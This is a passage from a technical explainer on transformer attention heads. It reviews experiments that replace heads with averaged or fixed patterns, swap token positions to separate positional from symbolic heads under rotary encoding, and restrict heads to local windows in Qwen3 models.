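With ε and δ both 0.1 and V equal to 4, the limit is 0.56. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long sink vector, so such a head's output can be small only if the sink vector is short.

The length of a marker's vector doesn't show whether the vector is constant across texts or summarises each one. Testing that requires swapping vectors between texts. For BERT's [SEP], the short vectors and the marker's attention to itself already suggest that attending to it is a no-op in most heads. This is less clear for [CLS], because the link between attention weight and vector length is weaker and at least the last layer does gather information, so the swap would be the most informative experiment for that marker.

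## Whether heads that match a template depend on the words

A head that attends to the previous token may be following position alone, whatever the words are. Or it may be selecting a related word that usually comes just before, as with verbs and their subjects in the 2019 studies of BERT. On ordinary text, both kinds of head can have the same distance to the previous-token template. Telling them apart requires an intervention. Researchers have replaced a head's attention with a fixed matrix, moved the words around, and hidden distant tokens from some of the heads.

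### Replacing attention with its average

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, measured how much a trained model loses when its attention no longer depends on the text. They ran each head on many texts and averaged its attention matrices cell by cell. If $A_r$ is the head's matrix on text r and there are N texts, the constant matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} A_r$$

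They then made the head use C for every input. The value vectors still came from the current text, so the head moved information between tokens, but always between the same positions and in the same proportions.

Hassid and colleagues studied the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which all use bidirectional attention. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its output for each of six tasks. Replacing every head's attention matrix with a constant one lowered scores by 8% on average. Replacing half of them caused little or no loss, and a few scores rose slightly. To choose which half to replace, they let each head use a mixture of its normal and constant matrices, trained the proportions, and picked the heads that relied least on the normal matrix.

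The average loss hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa's base model, including a version in which all the heads output nothing. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, is the share of attention's benefit that remains when every matrix is constant.

| Task | Normal attention | Constant matrices | No attention | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
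| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

Finding names benefits greatly from attention, but nearly all of that benefit comes from attending to the same positions every time. Less of the benefit comes from fixed positions when judging whether one sentence follows from another, probably because this requires comparing particular words whose positions vary. The paraphrase scores are harder to interpret, since some of the constant models did little better than always giving the most common answer. The acceptability score fell by a third, although the largest drop reported in the paper's text is 20%. This result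 suggests that RoBERTa uses differences in attention between sentences, as the acceptability classifiers described earlier did.

Hassid and colleagues also found that the models with the best original scores lost the most. They tested only six models, all from 2021 or earlier, so this trend is weak evidence about current models.

Performance fell more on predicting hidden words than on the six tasks. With all heads constant, the logarithm of the perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty, rose by between 1 and 1.5 for the three base models. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity grew about threefold to fourfold. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which specialised them in predicting hidden words and left them less able to adapt. They cite ELECTRA, a model trained on a different task, for which the logarithm rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much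 worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so it had less room to get worse. Another possible explanation is that predicting a specific word requires information from specific places.

### Diagonals in the constant matrices

About 90% of the constant matrices for RoBERTa's base model had a diagonal pattern, in which tokens attend mostly to themselves or their neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on [CLS] or [SEP], and some had both patterns. Far fewer of BERT's heads passed Clark and colleagues' stricter test for positional heads, but Hassid and colleagues judged the matrices by eye and counted a token's attention to itself as part of the diagonal pattern.

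The [SEP] columns also depend on how the researchers arranged the input. [SEP] normally follows the last word, so its position varies with sentence length, and averaging would spread the attention it receives over several columns. Hassid and colleagues moved it to a fixed position at the end, after the padding that fills up short inputs. A head that attends to [SEP] wherever it appears would therefore have a clear [SEP] column in its constant matrix.

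A diagonal in the average does not show that the head had the same diagonal on every text. For texts of equal length and a positional template T, the average squared difference from the template splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_r \|A_r - T\|_F^2 \;=\; \|C - T\|_F^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_r \|A_r - C\|_F^2$$

The first part is the gap between the head's average pattern and the template. The second is how much the head's attention varies from text to text, which a constant matrix removes.

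Suppose one head always splits a token's attention equally between the previous token and the token five places back. Another head gives all of it to the previous token in half of the texts and to the token five places back in the other half. The two heads have the same average matrix, and the first part is 0.5 per row for both. The second part is 0 for the steady head and 0.5 for the switching one. A constant matrix reproduces the steady head exactly but removes the switching head's dependence on the text.

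Neither part of the formula can be negative, so the variation cannot exceed the total on the left. A head that is very close to a positional template on every text must therefore also be close to its own average, and fixing its attention at that average would change its weights very little. However, a head can vary little without being close to a given template. For example, a head that always spreads its attention evenly does not vary at all, but its distance to the previous-token template is almost 1 on a long text.

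This guarantee holds only for texts like those in the sample. If the relevant word were always the previous one in those texts, the attention pattern of a head that finds the relevant word would not vary either. Constant matrices can therefore show that a model does not need a head's attention to vary on certain texts, but they don't show how the head determines where to attend.

### Translation models built with fixed heads

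Two groups had already trained translation models in which some heads' attention patterns don't depend on the words. These models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which generates the translation. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer. Three of the fixed heads matched the previous-, current- and next-token templates exactly. The other four spread their attention over the earlier words, the later words or the whole sentence. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

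| Encoder heads per layer | English to German | German to English | Vietnamese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight learned | 25.02 | 30.99 | 26.15 |
| Seven fixed, one learned | 24.63 | 30.61 | 29.16 |
| Eight fixed | 24.64 | 30.56 | 28.97 |
| One learned | 23.87 | 30.17 | 25.03 |

Fixing the heads lowered scores by less than half a point for translation between German and English, but raised them by about three points for translation from Vietnamese, where the model had only 133,000 training sentences instead of 2.9 million. With so little data, the model evidently benefits from not having to learn the positional patterns. In the German results, even a single learned head scored within about a point of eight, so those results can show only a small benefit from any set of heads.

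Switching off individual patterns after training gives a better idea of their importance. In the two German directions, removing the previous-token pattern lowered scores by 3.05 and 3.26 points, and removing the next-token pattern lowered them by 2.08 and 1.36. Removing the current-token pattern made almost no difference, probably because each layer carries a token's own vector forward anyway.

The learned head mattered more for words with several meanings, where the clue to the right meaning may be anywhere in the sentence. Raganato and colleagues tested such words on models with a one-layer decoder. In one test, accuracy was 80.4% with eight learned heads and 79.3% with seven fixed heads and one learned head. It fell to 76.1% when they switched off the learned head.

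You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed the decoder's self-attention as well. Each head's weights followed a bell curve centred on the previous, current or next token, with 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 one token away and 0.05 two tokens away. Replacing learned heads with fixed ones changed BLEU from 30.0 to 30.3 on a small English–German dataset and from 26.8 to 26.3 on a large one. On English–Romanian, BLEU was 33.0 with learned heads, 32.9 with fixed heads and 27.0 with no self-attention.

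On a long text, one of these heads centred on the previous token has a distance of 0.61 to the previous-token template, because 60% of its attention falls elsewhere. Its attention doesn't depend on the words at all, so a middling distance doesn't show that a head responds to them. You et al. also tried heads that put all their weight on one token, which match a template exactly. These scored up to one point lower than the bell curves.

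The fixed models were worse at making a verb agree with its subject, and the gap widened as the distance between verb and subject grew. Fixing the attention from the decoder to the source sentence did far more damage, cutting the score on the small dataset from 30.3 to 21.1. Which source word to translate next depends on the sentence, and a rule based on position often picks the wrong one.

These experiments show what a model can learn to do without. They are weaker evidence about heads in ordinary models, because the rest of a model trained with fixed heads can learn to compensate. You et al. found signs of this when they trained English–Romanian models without feed-forward layers. Removing those layers lowered the score by 3.2 points in models with fixed heads, compared with 1.8 in models with learned ones.

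More recent work applies the idea to models that predict the next token. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces selected heads with their averaged patterns during training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) concludes that a fixed operator averaged over a corpus leaves some aspects of a model's behaviour relatively unchanged.

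### Moving the words

A more direct test of whether a head follows position is to rearrange the text. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional on a text if its attention stays at the same places when the earlier tokens change places, and symbolic if its attention moves with them. Write $s(x, j)$ for the score, before the softmax, that the last token gives to token x at position j. For every reordering π of the earlier tokens, the definitions require

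$$\text{positional: } s(x_{\pi(j)},\, j) = s(x_j,\, j) \qquad \text{symbolic: } s(x_j,\, \pi(j)) = s(x_j,\, j)$$

Suppose the last token of a text attends to three earlier tokens, "red", "green" and "blue", with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The table shows what happens when "green" and "blue" trade places.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | red 0.1 | green 0.2 | blue 0.7 |
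| Swapped text, positional head | red 0.1 | blue 0.2 | green 0.7 |
| Swapped text, symbolic head | red 0.1 | blue 0.7 | green 0.2 |

Before the swap, the two heads have identical weights, so they are equally far from every template. Only the swap reveals that one of them favours the third position and the other favours "blue".

Real heads are seldom purely positional or purely symbolic, so Urrutia and colleagues give each head a score for both. For a swap of positions i and j, let $v = (a_i, a_j)$ be the weights before the swap and $v'$ the weights at the same positions afterwards. The positional score is the cosine similarity of $v'$ and $v$ (their dot product divided by the product of their lengths). The symbolic score is the cosine similarity of $v'$ and $(a_j, a_i)$, the original weights in reverse order.

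In the example, the positional head has a positional score of 1 and a symbolic score of 0.28/0.53, or about 0.53. The symbolic head has these scores reversed. If the weights at the two positions were 0.4 and 0.5 instead of 0.2 and 0.7, the lower score would be 0.98, because swapping two similar weights changes little. The full method therefore averages over many swaps and counts those between very different weights more heavily.

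A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1 on both the positional and symbolic measures. Urrutia and colleagues prove that only such a head can be exactly positional and exactly symbolic at once, leaving aside the last token's attention to itself.

They tested Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on lists of 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", each list followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. They swapped statements among nine evenly spaced places in the list and measured the average attention from the end of the prompt to each statement. Heads in the early layers tended to be positional, and those in the late layers tended to be more symbolic.

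The scores also depended on which person in the list the question was about. Symbolic behaviour dominated for the first person, and the balance gradually shifted for people further down. A head's two scores therefore describe its behaviour on a particular prompt, much like the template scores of heads with several behaviours.

This test provides little information about previous-token heads, because it measures attention from one token to statements that may be hundreds of tokens away. A perfect previous-token head would put nearly all of its weight on the token just before the end, which is outside the list. Its scores would depend on the tiny weights left over, since cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the weights, whatever their size.

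The repeated random tokens used on GPT-2 small come closer to the right test. Even on these tokens, the strongest previous-token head matched its template almost perfectly, so it must be following position or order. The next two heads scored only about half as high. A useful next check would be whether they score higher on ordinary text, where the previous word is more often relevant.

### Rotary position encoding

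Gemma, Llama and Qwen encode position by rotation, a method known as RoPE. It splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before taking the dot product, it turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the arrows for a query at position i and a key at position j have lengths |q| and |k| and start out at an angle φ to each other, the pair adds

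$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\varphi + (i-j)\,\theta\big)$$

to the score. The vectors determine φ, and the distance between the tokens determines the rest. Each pair has its own rotation speed θ, or frequency. The fastest pairs in Gemma 2 complete a turn in six or seven tokens, while the slowest need about 60,000. At the slowest speeds, the distance hardly affects the score, so the head can find a matching token wherever it is.

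Urrutia and colleagues calculated the two scores separately for each frequency. In Gemma 2, low frequencies were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately high ones with positional behaviour. At the highest frequencies, some heads scored high on both, meaning their attention to the statements was nearly even.

That last result may partly come from averaging over whole statements. A statement like the one about Alice is about six tokens long, so the fastest pairs rotate almost a full turn within it and their peaks and troughs cancel out. High frequencies help distinguish adjacent tokens, and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) links them to previous-token heads, with a correlation of 0.68 in a Llama model.

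To test whether the frequencies cause the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single frequency. The models learned to return the item at a given position only when the frequency was high enough, and to find the item that matched a given symbol only when the frequency was low enough. A harder task was to return the last of several matching items. No purely positional or purely symbolic head in their simple models can do this, because the answer depends on both the symbol and the order. Models with one frequency failed, but models with two succeeded when one frequency was zero and the other was not too high.

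A head can therefore need both kinds of behaviour for a single job. In Gemma 2, the first head in layer 12 scored fairly high on both. Most of the strength of its vectors was in the lowest frequencies, and some was spread over the middle ones.

### Hiding distant tokens

If a head needs only nearby tokens, hiding the others should do no harm. If a share p of a token's attention went to the hidden tokens, the softmax multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − p) so that they still sum to 1. For a perfect previous-token head, p is 0 and the weights don't change.

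In *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) used this restriction to save memory on long texts, and had to choose which heads to restrict. They limited between 25% and 87.5% of the heads to the latest 1,024 tokens in four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters.

One approach ranks heads by how local they are and restricts the most local ones. The simplest of the study's six rankings, adapted from Clark and colleagues, uses the share of a head's attention that falls inside a window containing the current token and the 1,023 before it. This share is the head's overlap score for a template that marks those tokens. Another ranking starts with the heads that have the lowest duplicate-token and induction scores on repeated random tokens. A third also uses the share inside the window but counts each attention weight according to its estimated effect on the model's loss.

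The alternative is to test sets of heads and keep those that work. Models this size have hundreds of heads or more, too many to test every combination, so the BOSCH search proceeds in stages. It first measures, layer by layer, how much performance drops when some of the heads are restricted. It then assigns more of the restrictions to the less sensitive layers, and finally searches for the best heads in several layers at once.

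The table gives the eight-billion-parameter model's average scores on a test of finding facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The unrestricted model scores 99.1.

| Heads chosen by | 25% restricted | 50% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention inside the window | 95.8 | 84.4 | 22.6 | 13.2 |
| Duplicate-token and induction scores | 94.1 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 33.9 |
| Share inside the window, weighted by effect | 94.2 | 89.3 | 63.4 | 29.0 |
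| Search | 98.9 | 90.3 | 72.7 | 42.5 |

The plain share is a good guide when only a quarter of the heads are restricted, but it is nearly useless at 75%. For the smallest model, it already does poorly at 50%, where the model scores 12.3 with the plain share and 78.3 with the search.

An average share can miss rare but important behaviour. If a head attends to distant tokens only while the model produces a ten-token answer in a 32,000-token text, just 0.03% of its attention falls outside the window. The head looks almost perfectly local, although the answer may depend on it. Conversely, a head that uses the first token as an attention sink looks long-range because it gives much of its attention to a distant position, even if it never uses distant content.

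Rare behaviour cannot be the whole explanation, though. Another ranking measures only the distance between the last token of the answer and the token the head attends to most strongly from there. It scored 98.0 with a quarter of the heads restricted but 13.0 with three quarters restricted.

Ghaddar and colleagues argue that the heads' roles are entangled, so restricting some heads changes what the others need to do. For example, two heads might retrieve the same distant fact, so the model could lose either one but not both. Because a ranking scores each head with all the others intact, it cannot detect this.

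If locality were a fixed property of each head, the best 25% of heads to restrict would all be among the best 50%. In the eight-billion-parameter model, 26% of the heads that the search restricted at the 25% level were unrestricted at the 50% level. Swapping these heads into the 50% set in place of randomly chosen members lowered the score from 90.3 to 79.5. However, almost any random change to an optimised set could lower its score. Repeating the search at the same level would show how much of the difference between the sets is due to chance.

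The comparison also favours the search on this test, because the search chose heads by their performance on 64 examples of a similar task. On LongBench, a broader set of mostly long-text tasks, the gaps between the methods were smaller. With 75% of the heads restricted, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 31.6 with the search, 29.3 with the best ranking and 26.0 with the plain share, all far below the unrestricted model's 57.1.

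Grouping heads also put the rankings at a disadvantage. In these models, several heads share the same keys and values, and restricting only some of those heads saves no memory. Ghaddar and colleagues therefore restricted whole groups, four heads at a time in the eight-billion-parameter model, and gave each group the average of its heads' scores. A group with three local heads and one long-range head could score as fairly local, so the results partly test how well the averages describe groups.

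After another 2.5 billion tokens of training, the models with 75% of their heads restricted had almost recovered their fact-finding scores, whether the heads were chosen by the search or by the ranking weighted by effect. The search kept an advantage on LongBench, but it took between 4 and 14 hours on eight GPUs, while the rankings took less than an hour.
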